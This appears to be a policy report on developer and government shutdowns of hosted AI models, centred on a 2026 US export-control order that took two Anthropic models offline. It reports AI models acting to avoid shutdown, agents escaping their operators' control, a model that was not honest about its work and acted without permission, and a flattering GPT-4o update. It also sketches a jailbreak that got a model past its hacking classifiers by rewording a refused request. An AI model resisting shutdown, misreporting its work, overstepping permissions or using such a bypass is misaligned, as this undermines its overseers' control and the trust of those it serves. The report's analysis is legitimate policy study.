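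The Pentagon moved off Claude faster than the contractor had feared. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and that Maven had moved months earlier. By early October, about a month after the six-month deadline set in March, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to the BBC story carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, had an interest in calling the change a success, but he also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

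Seven months is a short time to replace a weapon, but a long time to be without software that people use every day. The Pentagon avoided that gap because its copies of Claude kept running while it looked for alternatives. A customer using a hosted model might not be able to do the same. If a replacement takes seven months, six months' notice leaves the customer without a model for one month, while a few hours' notice, which is what customers had in June, leaves them without one for nearly seven.

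The June shutdown caused less disruption than this suggests. Forrester notes in *Total Recall* that the models were so new that most companies had not yet built anything important on them, and warns that they may have done so by the time of a later suspension. Forrester also advises against assuming that switching to a foreign model is an easy solution, since foreign models carry their own export control risks. A second American supplier protects a European customer from a dispute with the first, but not from an order that covers both.

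Users can often switch easily from a stopped AI model to another, and this difference still reduces the leverage of a shutdown more than any other. It applies well to simple uses but only partly to integrated agents, which take months to move. It doesn't apply where the same government has power over every adequate substitute.

### Checking the reason

If a manufacturer grounds a jet because of a cracked part, the air force's own engineers can usually examine the part, but a customer whose hosted model is shut down has nothing to examine. Buyers in the older disputes often could not tell whether a kill switch existed, whereas customers of hosted AI know that the developer can stop the model but are unsure why it did.

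An honest developer may have good evidence of a danger that no customer has seen. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every ten million conversations. On average, a company that holds 10,000 conversations a month would wait more than 80 years to see it, while a developer whose users hold 100 million conversations a day would see it ten times a day. The developer could therefore withdraw a model that, in that company's experience, had never gone wrong.

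Publishing the evidence may not be an option either, because a developer that released a working jailbreak to justify a shutdown would also give it to attackers. Secrecy can be the responsible choice, but a developer or government would also choose it if the stated danger were a pretext.

Even specialists who see the evidence may disagree about how serious a jailbreak is, because the industry has no accepted scale for severity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. An ordinary customer would struggle to judge any of these. Anthropic also has an interest in the scale, since it maintains that the June jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

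In June, the developer, Anthropic, objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, took the government's side and described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. ISACA, a professional association whose members include IT auditors, concluded that outsiders could hardly know who was right.

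Some outsiders did check parts of the story. Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on older and weaker models, and reported that every one it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. R Street, a think tank, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought they showed only the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Experts can therefore review claims about a model's danger, at least when they have both the model and the evidence.

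But expert review doesn't help customers much on the day of the shutdown. Anthropic's full account came 18 days after the order, and most customers had to rely on someone else's account of the results. Reviewers may also examine the wrong claim. Tech Policy Press mentions a later, single-source report that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this. If the report is true, even a perfect analysis of the jailbreak would have missed part of the reason for the order.

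Some older products, including Huawei's equipment and the F-35 with its sealed units, were nearly as hard to judge, but their buyers had at least some physical object or code to study. A customer of a hosted model normally has only a record of the requests it sent and the answers it received.

The lack of evidence also weakens the argument from the source of the danger. Customers should welcome a shutdown that protects them, but they first have to believe the danger is real. Meanwhile, they experience the inconvenience directly. The safeguard that Anthropic added before restoring Fable 5, the other model in the June order, blocks more harmless coding requests than before and passes them to an older model. A programmer affected by this gets worse service but never sees the attack that the safeguard may have prevented.

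This difference survives its counterexamples better than any other, and it makes developer shutdown harder to accept.

### A system that acts to avoid shutdown

AI models sometimes act to avoid being shut down, which a product such as a tractor does not do. TechRound reports that a Berkeley study found this behaviour in seven frontier models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.5. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act cite this danger. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece against the bill, quotes its warning that AI systems can "go rogue" and even resist.

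A company whose AI agent has interfered with the company's own controls might be glad that the developer could stop it from outside. Buyers of jets and tractors never had this reason to want a supplier's switch. In most other situations, a careful buyer would rather hold the only switch.

A shutdown that has to overcome resistance may affect more people. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, causing more disruption for everyone else. Other customers would then have to rely on the developer's account of how far the agent had spread, which they could seldom check.

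The evidence so far supports only a modest conclusion, because clearer explanations eliminated the resistance to shutdown in some of the tests Thorstad reviewed. Resistance would change the comparison most if an agent had moved its activity onto machines the developer doesn't control, because cutting the power to the developer's own servers might not stop it.

A substitute helps customers whether or not they trust the supplier, but the argument that stopping a dangerous model protects them relies on trust in the supplier or whoever ordered the shutdown. A buyer who can't check the reason for a shutdown should therefore give more weight to substitutes and advance notice than to the supplier's stated purpose.

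| Difference | Direction | How far it survives its counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of danger:** a faulty model can harm its user and others | Easier to accept | Well for malfunctions; poorly for misuse by strangers, where innocent customers lose a working model |
| **Service, not good:** a hosted model stops when the provider stops serving it | Easier to accept | Well against complaints about security and ownership; not against leverage, as the F-35's dependence on support shows |
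| **Reach:** a withdrawal usually hits every customer and costs the developer revenue | Easier to accept | Weakly; developers can block single accounts, and governments can order selective cut-offs |
| **Substitutes:** customers can move to another model | Easier to accept | Well for simple uses; partly for integrated agents, which can take months to move; poorly if one government can reach every good substitute |
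| **Evidence:** customers can rarely check that a model is dangerous | Harder to accept | Almost fully; experts with access can test some claims, but usually after the shutdown |
| **Resistance:** the system may act to avoid shutdown | Both: customers gain a reason to want an outside switch, but may face broader shutdowns | Partly; simple instructions removed the behaviour in some tests, and developers can cut the power to hosted models |

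## For what reasons have developers withdrawn models or cut customers off?

A customer who can't check the reason for a shutdown can still look at why developers have cut off access before. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each withdrew models or services on their own initiative. In one case, OpenAI acted because a chatbot was encouraging people's worst impulses. Anthropic cut off a customer because a rival was reportedly about to buy it. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's newest models was different because the government ordered it.

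### Withdrawals that reached everyone

The clearest example of a developer withdrawing a model for safety reasons is OpenAI's rollback of an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could tell from user feedback and their own monitoring that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI thought could endanger their mental health.

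ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Those using GPT-4o permanently lost the update but could keep using the earlier version. OpenAI responded to complaints about the update itself, not about its removal.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described a default personality that users might find uncomfortable or distressing, but did not call this a safety problem. In its fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI raised "safety concerns", and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also treats the behaviour as harmful. Both descriptions are fair, because the same fault made the product worse and put some users at risk. So even an honest company has some choice about whether to call a withdrawal a safety measure.

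The episode also supports letting developers withdraw models after release. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed eight older models from ChatGPT without notice, including GPT-4o, and moved existing conversations to the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. This was a product decision. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) explains that OpenAI wanted to get rid of a confusing menu of models. The change applied only to ChatGPT, so businesses that had built their own software on GPT-4o kept access to it.

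Many users were furious, even though OpenAI had given them a newer model that was stronger for most purposes. Some said GPT-5 was worse at creative work and emotional nuance. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who credited the old model with helping them through anxiety and depression, and *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that OpenAI also lost subscribers. Sam Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it by default. He called the sudden removal "a mistake", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

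OpenAI did not give a safety reason for this removal, though it could have. Shortly before, it had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It restored the model within days. If it had called the removal a safety measure, users could not easily have told whether that was the real reason. Willison also reports the academic Casey Fiesler's point that people who rely on a model for life advice might be hurt by losing it without warning.

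Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again, but he did not specify how much. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave most users 15 days' notice. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to a help page from OpenAI (2026), so they had about nine weeks. Such retirements are now routine. OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March, and its *Model Release Notes* record the retirement of two more little-used models in May.

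Later in 2026, two developers made safety decisions about models that customers did not yet have. On 1 September, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had paused development of new models. At the end of the month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, explains that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks alone but worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

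After the flattery episode, OpenAI said it would let problems such as deception block a launch even when other measures looked good, and the Astra decision fits that commitment. The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a product for safety, but weaker evidence about shutting down deployed models, because cancelling a release doesn't break anything customers have already built.

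### Cut-offs aimed at particular customers

In early June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of its supply of Claude to Windsurf, whose programming tool offered models from several developers. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Windsurf protested in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which is now on the website of Cognition, the AI coding company that bought Windsurf that July. Windsurf said it had received less than a week's notice and had always been willing to pay, and it warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry. It stopped offering the affected models directly to free users and cut the price of a Google model to draw paying users away from Claude.

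Anthropic said it cut Windsurf's access to Claude partly because it was short of computing power. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, also said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", which The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) describes as the main reason. The takeover is the best explanation, because a shortage could explain why Anthropic had to restrict some customer's access, but not why it chose Windsurf. The American Bazaar noted that competing coding tools, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have had direct access to Anthropic's newest models from launch day, while Windsurf had none. Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, but that gave it as much reason to cut off Cursor.

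Later events support this. The OpenAI deal collapsed, Google hired Windsurf's founders, and Cognition bought what remained. On 16 July, about six weeks after the cut-off, Windsurf's paying users regained direct access to Claude, in a newer version. A Windsurf executive told TechTalks that restoring Claude had been users' most frequent request, although usage had not dropped significantly during the cut-off (*Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact*, 2025). Windsurf had an interest in playing down the damage, but it did have other models to offer. Its users could also connect their own Anthropic accounts, so Anthropic was still willing to sell Claude to the same programmers.

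Anthropic does not seem to have demanded anything from Windsurf, so this wasn't leverage in the strict sense. It didn't want to supply a competitor, which most companies would consider reasonable. But the next start-up that gets an offer from one of Anthropic's rivals now knows it may lose access to Claude if it accepts, and an explicit threat would have had much the same effect on its decision.

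Anthropic next restricted a whole class of companies. It already refused to serve customers in China and several other countries. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025), it extended the ban, with no end date, to companies controlled from those countries, wherever they operate, including any more than 50 per cent owned by companies based there. The Decoder mentions ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among those that could be affected.

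Anthropic's reasons for banning Chinese-owned companies resemble Britain's case against Huawei, except that Anthropic was the supplier and the Chinese companies were its customers. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its managers want. The ban therefore applies however well a customer behaves. A Chinese-owned retailer in Singapore that used Claude to answer customers' emails would lose access just as a weapons maker would.

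The announcement combines motives that a buyer would want to keep apart. Anthropic said it feared that its models could be put to military and intelligence uses. It also objected that Chinese companies might improve their own models by training them on Claude's answers, and then compete with companies from the US and allied countries. It called for strong export controls as well. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) pointed out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly advocated technological sanctions on China. Anthropic may sincerely regard all of this as one danger, but a foreign customer would see a private company pursuing a foreign policy.

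Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) suggests that the companies affected might build their own models. OpenAI's products were already unavailable in China, which had encouraged Chinese companies to do so.

Three weeks later, Microsoft cut off a customer over how it used the service. On 6 August, the Guardian had reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and on 25 September it disabled certain storage and AI services used by the unit. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that Microsoft was a company rather than a government and, like any company, could decide what to offer its customers. Its cybersecurity work for Israel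 would continue.

Smith said the reviewers had looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, because the company had promised not to read customers' files. He thanked the Guardian for information that this promise had kept Microsoft from seeing. A provider that respects its customers' privacy may therefore have to learn of misuse from a newspaper. In this case, the cut-off came 50 days after the article, and by then the unit appears to have moved its data. According to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit moved it within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented.

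The cut-off may therefore have done more to end Microsoft's involvement than to end the surveillance. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups thought the cut-off was too narrow and urged Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by Israeli government bodies.

### Motive and scope

| Case | Main reason | Who lost access | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Safety | Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT, who got the earlier version instead | Permanently |
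| Windsurf, June 2025 | Competition | One company and its users | About six weeks |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | A simpler product | Everyone using ChatGPT | Less than a week for paying users |
| Chinese-controlled companies, September 2025 | National security and competition | Companies with the wrong owners | No end date |
| Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Breach of the terms of use | One unit of one customer | No end date |
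| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Low use | Everyone using ChatGPT, though business and education customers kept limited access until April | Permanently |

The table seems to show that safety withdrawals affect everyone, while cut-offs made for other reasons affect only particular customers. The only case that a developer explained mainly by a fault in its model affected users broadly, and the commercial and geopolitical cut-offs were selective.

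The breadth of a shutdown doesn't reliably show the reason for it. OpenAI twice withdrew GPT-4o from all of ChatGPT for ordinary product reasons, so a broad withdrawal doesn't prove that a model was dangerous. Microsoft's cut-off was highly selective, but it was also a safety shutdown because it was meant to stop harm that Microsoft's services made possible. The GPT-4o rollback had to reach everyone because the fault was in the model, whereas Microsoft was dealing with one customer's misuse.

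Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and only one of them was a broad safety withdrawal. Even if developers made only half of their safety withdrawals broad, a single case would have an even chance of being broad. The sample is also skewed towards disputes that made the news. Closing a fraudster's account is a selective cut-off for safety, but hardly anyone hears about it. Three companies account for all six cases, and two of the three selective ones were Anthropic's, so the selective cases may reflect that company's practices more than the industry's.

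The companies were fairly candid about their reasons. Kaplan said that Anthropic didn't want to supply a rival, and OpenAI didn't present its August removal as a safety measure. These cases offer little evidence that developers routinely disguise commercial decisions as safety measures. But developers had little need to do so, because their terms already let them cut off a customer for many reasons besides safety.

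Buyers should worry about that freedom, because all three companies used the ordinary controls of a hosted service, and nothing in the technology restricts those controls to emergencies. A developer that promises to shut down a dangerous model can still, without breaking that promise, cut off a customer because a competitor buys it or because the developer objects to its shareholders. Even buyers who trust a developer's statements about safety need to know what else it might use the same controls for.

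## Was the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models a safety measure or leverage?

The US government imposed the June 2026 shutdown over Anthropic's objection, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had chosen their own cut-offs in 2025. The government kept export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for eighteen days. Officials said national security required the controls, Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding, and several European politicians saw a display of American power.

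### From launch to return

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted organisations that find and fix weaknesses in important software. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

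Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past the classifiers. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

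At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the US. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone but kept its older models running. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 pm.

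Lutnick relented in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence rules again. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

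In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to the fallback model, Opus 4.8. The company also promised to give government testers early access to new models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will report significant jailbreaks to officials and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises continued earlier work, so it is hard to say how much the government gained from the shutdown.

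The first repairs did not satisfy the government. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had asked for more (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has held two government advisory roles, to review Amazon's report. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts for testing the repairs. An attacker might similarly have the model fix another company's software, then compare the repaired code with the original to find the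 weakness.

Moussouris told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). More than 80 security executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter, according to a Reuters story published in Dawn (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's own tests.

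Officials still believed Amazon's findings were enough to prove a security risk, according to Politico reporting summarised by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members pressed him on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the AI testing centre.

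The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic and Moussouris judged the technique by what it had produced, which was little that other models couldn't do. An official could reply that the technique had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model behind them had hacking skills Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release. On this view it doesn't matter that GPT-5.5 could repair the same code, because GPT-5.5 had no comparable skills to unlock.

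*The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, suggests an experiment that could settle whether the jailbreak was dangerous. It would use real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found a usable weakness that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not find. Testers who did not know where the weakness was would attack the software, some using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique and others using the weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did better, the jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published results cover the flaws in Amazon's report, not this harder case.

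The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated. According to a New York Times report cited by Christakis, some of the officials involved later regarded the document behind the alarm as misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Nobody outside the government can yet say how much further the technique might have gone.

### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

David Sacks, the White House adviser who spoke most openly for the government's side, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Sacks, whose account Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the government then imposed the controls reluctantly. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic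 had at first dismissed the problem and declined to act. A source close to the company said Anthropic had not refused to resolve the problem.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because fixing a model differs from withdrawing it. Fable 5 was still online when the letter arrived, so Anthropic had not withdrawn it when officials asked. It is much less clear whether Anthropic also refused to fix it. A satisfactory fix took more than two weeks and more than one attempt, so a demand for an immediate fix was in practice a demand for withdrawal.

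Accounts also differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. An administration official said that officials had talked to Anthropic for hours, starting early on Friday. Both accounts could be true if the deadline came at the end of a longer argument. If 1 pm was the first contact, Anthropic had under four and a half hours before the letter. Even on the government's account, only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the order.

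The two sides disagreed about whether Amodei was reachable. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official said the company had reported that he was away at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Anthropic also says the government approved Fable 5's launch. Administration officials complained that the company had not followed an executive order of 2 June, which asked developers to share advanced models with the government before release. But the sharing scheme was voluntary, and the agencies had until August to set it up.

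### Why export control?

If officials wanted the models offline for everyone, they had few legal ways to order it, according to Christakis. No American agency can recall AI software as it might recall a medicine. The president's emergency economic powers require a declared emergency and a threat from abroad, and they exempt informational materials, which might include a chatbot's answers. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct companies to produce things, so it is poorly suited to making them stop.

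Export control was quicker because the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and privately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Kessler told Congress that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

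Lutnick seems to have understood that the letter would force Anthropic to take the models offline. When Amodei called him that evening to say it would, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official told Axios.

But the legal basis was weak. Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The other covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick used it to restrict all foreigners, including Canadians working in the US.

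The larger question is whether using a hosted model involves an export at all. Rozenshtein thinks the law would apply most easily to a model's weights, which users never receive. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a 2016 Commerce rule supports the same conclusion, because under that rule the ability to access a technology does not count as its release.

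The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can come closer to taking the technology itself through distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training its own system on the answers. But a skilled programmer can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the same regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the US as an export. The department could also adopt Rozenshtein's suggestion that dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, not particular answers.

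Few people expected Anthropic to test these arguments in court. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. Mowshowitz thought the company would probably have won a lawsuit, but that bringing one would have destroyed its chances of a settlement. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Because it complied, doubts about the order's legal basis did not delay the shutdown.

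### Three readings of the order

Christakis reads the order as a safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool. The way the dispute ended supports this reading, because government specialists tested Anthropic's changes, asked for better ones, and lifted the controls after approving them.

The order's inclusion of Mythos 5 is harder to explain. That model was available only to vetted organisations and did not depend on Fable 5's safeguards, so a way to bypass those safeguards was no reason to withdraw it. Mowshowitz points out that the order took a defensive tool away from the companies best placed to use it.

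An earlier dispute over access to Mythos may explain the shutdown. In the preceding weeks, the government had approved 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more. One of these was reportedly a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off its access when officials asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, although the New York Times reported that the agency had no part in the final decision. A fear that Mythos would leak to China fits the legal ground in Lutnick's letter better than the jailbreak does, though Anthropic says officials never mentioned this concern.

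On the second reading, the order continued the administration's feud with Anthropic. In February, after the company and the Pentagon disagreed over military uses of its models, the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Sacks had long accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to win favourable regulation, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

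Some of the officials' remarks support this reading. They complained about Anthropic's tone, its blog post and its choice of Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". One source told Axios that if nobody could make the models proof against jailbreaks, a change of attitude at the company might be enough, although that would not make a jailbreak any less dangerous. Quartz (2026) reported that President Trump later said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat but might have been "a week ago", and that he praised Amodei for responding quickly.

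The White House denied that the shutdown was connected to the Pentagon dispute, and it had been repairing relations with Anthropic before June. Anthropic had also given officials a reason to be afraid by describing Mythos for months as unusually dangerous. One security researcher remarked that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

European politicians offered the third interpretation, that Washington had shown its power over its allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country that depends on others for technology can be unplugged overnight. The left-wing politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony of the United States. Britain's prime minister reportedly asked for an exemption for British users and did not get one.

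Leverage over an ally normally involves a demand, but no government has reported that Washington asked for anything in return for restoring the models. Safety could also explain the refusal to exempt Britain. An official called an exemption "completely illogical", which it would have been if the aim was to keep an unsafe model away from everyone. Much of the European criticism was about what the US could do rather than what it intended. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control, which is true whatever Lutnick intended.

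### Which reading fits best?

Both sides report that the government first asked Anthropic to take the model down, and neither mentions an exception for Americans. This is strong evidence against the third reading, because a government that wanted to show foreigners their dependence would be unlikely to start by asking for a shutdown that also cut off its own citizens. It does not show whether the request was a safety measure or part of a feud, because a worldwide withdrawal was both the surest way to stop misuse and the most expensive outcome for Anthropic.

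The nationality rule seems to favour the European reading, but it came with the legal tool the government used. It was a poor security filter, because it barred a French hospital's security team from using Fable 5 but did not stop an American criminal from doing so. The government let American organisations have Mythos 5 back first, presumably to protect American infrastructure. That motive is less hostile than coercion, but it would do little to reassure an ally.

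The rule also creates a problem for the view that the shutdown was a safety measure. If Lutnick wanted Americans to lose the models too, he used a power over foreigners to do something it does not directly authorise. Even on the most charitable explanation of the June order, then, an official stretched the law to get the result he wanted, which gives buyers reason to doubt that the law will confine a kill switch to its proper purpose.

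The treatment of rivals is the best evidence for a feud. The government did not restrict GPT-5.5, although that model could do what Amazon had shown Fable 5 doing. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. An administration official had told Axios that other models were less capable than Mythos, and that any model at that level would need to go through the government. This account gained some support on 26 June, when OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. But OpenAI could negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

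The government has not published its evidence, but its secrecy is consistent with all three readings. Officials may also have acted on a sincere misunderstanding, in which case the shutdown would still be a safety measure, though a bad one. Jassy and Bessent were discussing a technical report that neither had written, and Mowshowitz suspects its meaning changed on the way to the White House.

The order was most likely a hasty safety measure, based on evidence that may not have justified it. Officials' dislike of Anthropic probably made them less patient with its objections. But they demanded technical repairs and ended the controls after eighteen days, which would be harder to explain if their main purpose had been punishment. There is very little evidence that they meant to coerce an ally.

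Officials have since used the shutdown to press other companies to submit to testing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) points out that the executive order of 2 June had explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't. This is not leverage as defined here, because the testing is about safety, but the same threat would work just as well for a demand unrelated to safety.

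When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he described an aim broader than computer security. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In August, five U.S. senators were still asking the administration which standards it applied and how a company could appeal (U.S. Senate, 2026).

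### A switch the developer did not want to use

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, but that this order did not meet that standard. Amodei had called for such a power in an essay earlier that month. So the company accepted the need for a kill switch, but had to operate it within five hours under an order it opposed.

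Mowshowitz thought the order was absurd, but he argued that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials first asked and saved its objections for later. That might have spared Anthropic the export controls and kept Mythos 5 running. Fable 5's customers would still have lost the model, on Friday afternoon instead of Friday night.

Most proposals for making a developer's shutdown acceptable begin with the developer, which could promise to use the switch only for safety or build a reputation for doing so. Even if Anthropic had sincerely made this promise in every contract, its customers would still have lost Fable 5, because the decision belonged to an official who had made no such promise.

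Anthropic's opposition does not show that the order was wrong either. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and it had a strong commercial reason to keep its best model on sale. Customers could not rely on its word alone that the jailbreak was harmless, and even if Anthropic was right, it could not keep the model running for them.

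## Why did the Pentagon treat a developer's safety limits as a threat?

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, partly because it feared that the company might switch off a model during a war. Anthropic had no way to switch off the copies of Claude that worried the Pentagon, because they ran on closed networks. Three months later, the US government made Anthropic switch off two models. The dispute with the Pentagon began with two limits in a contract, and the two courts that heard it disagreed about whether the company was a danger.

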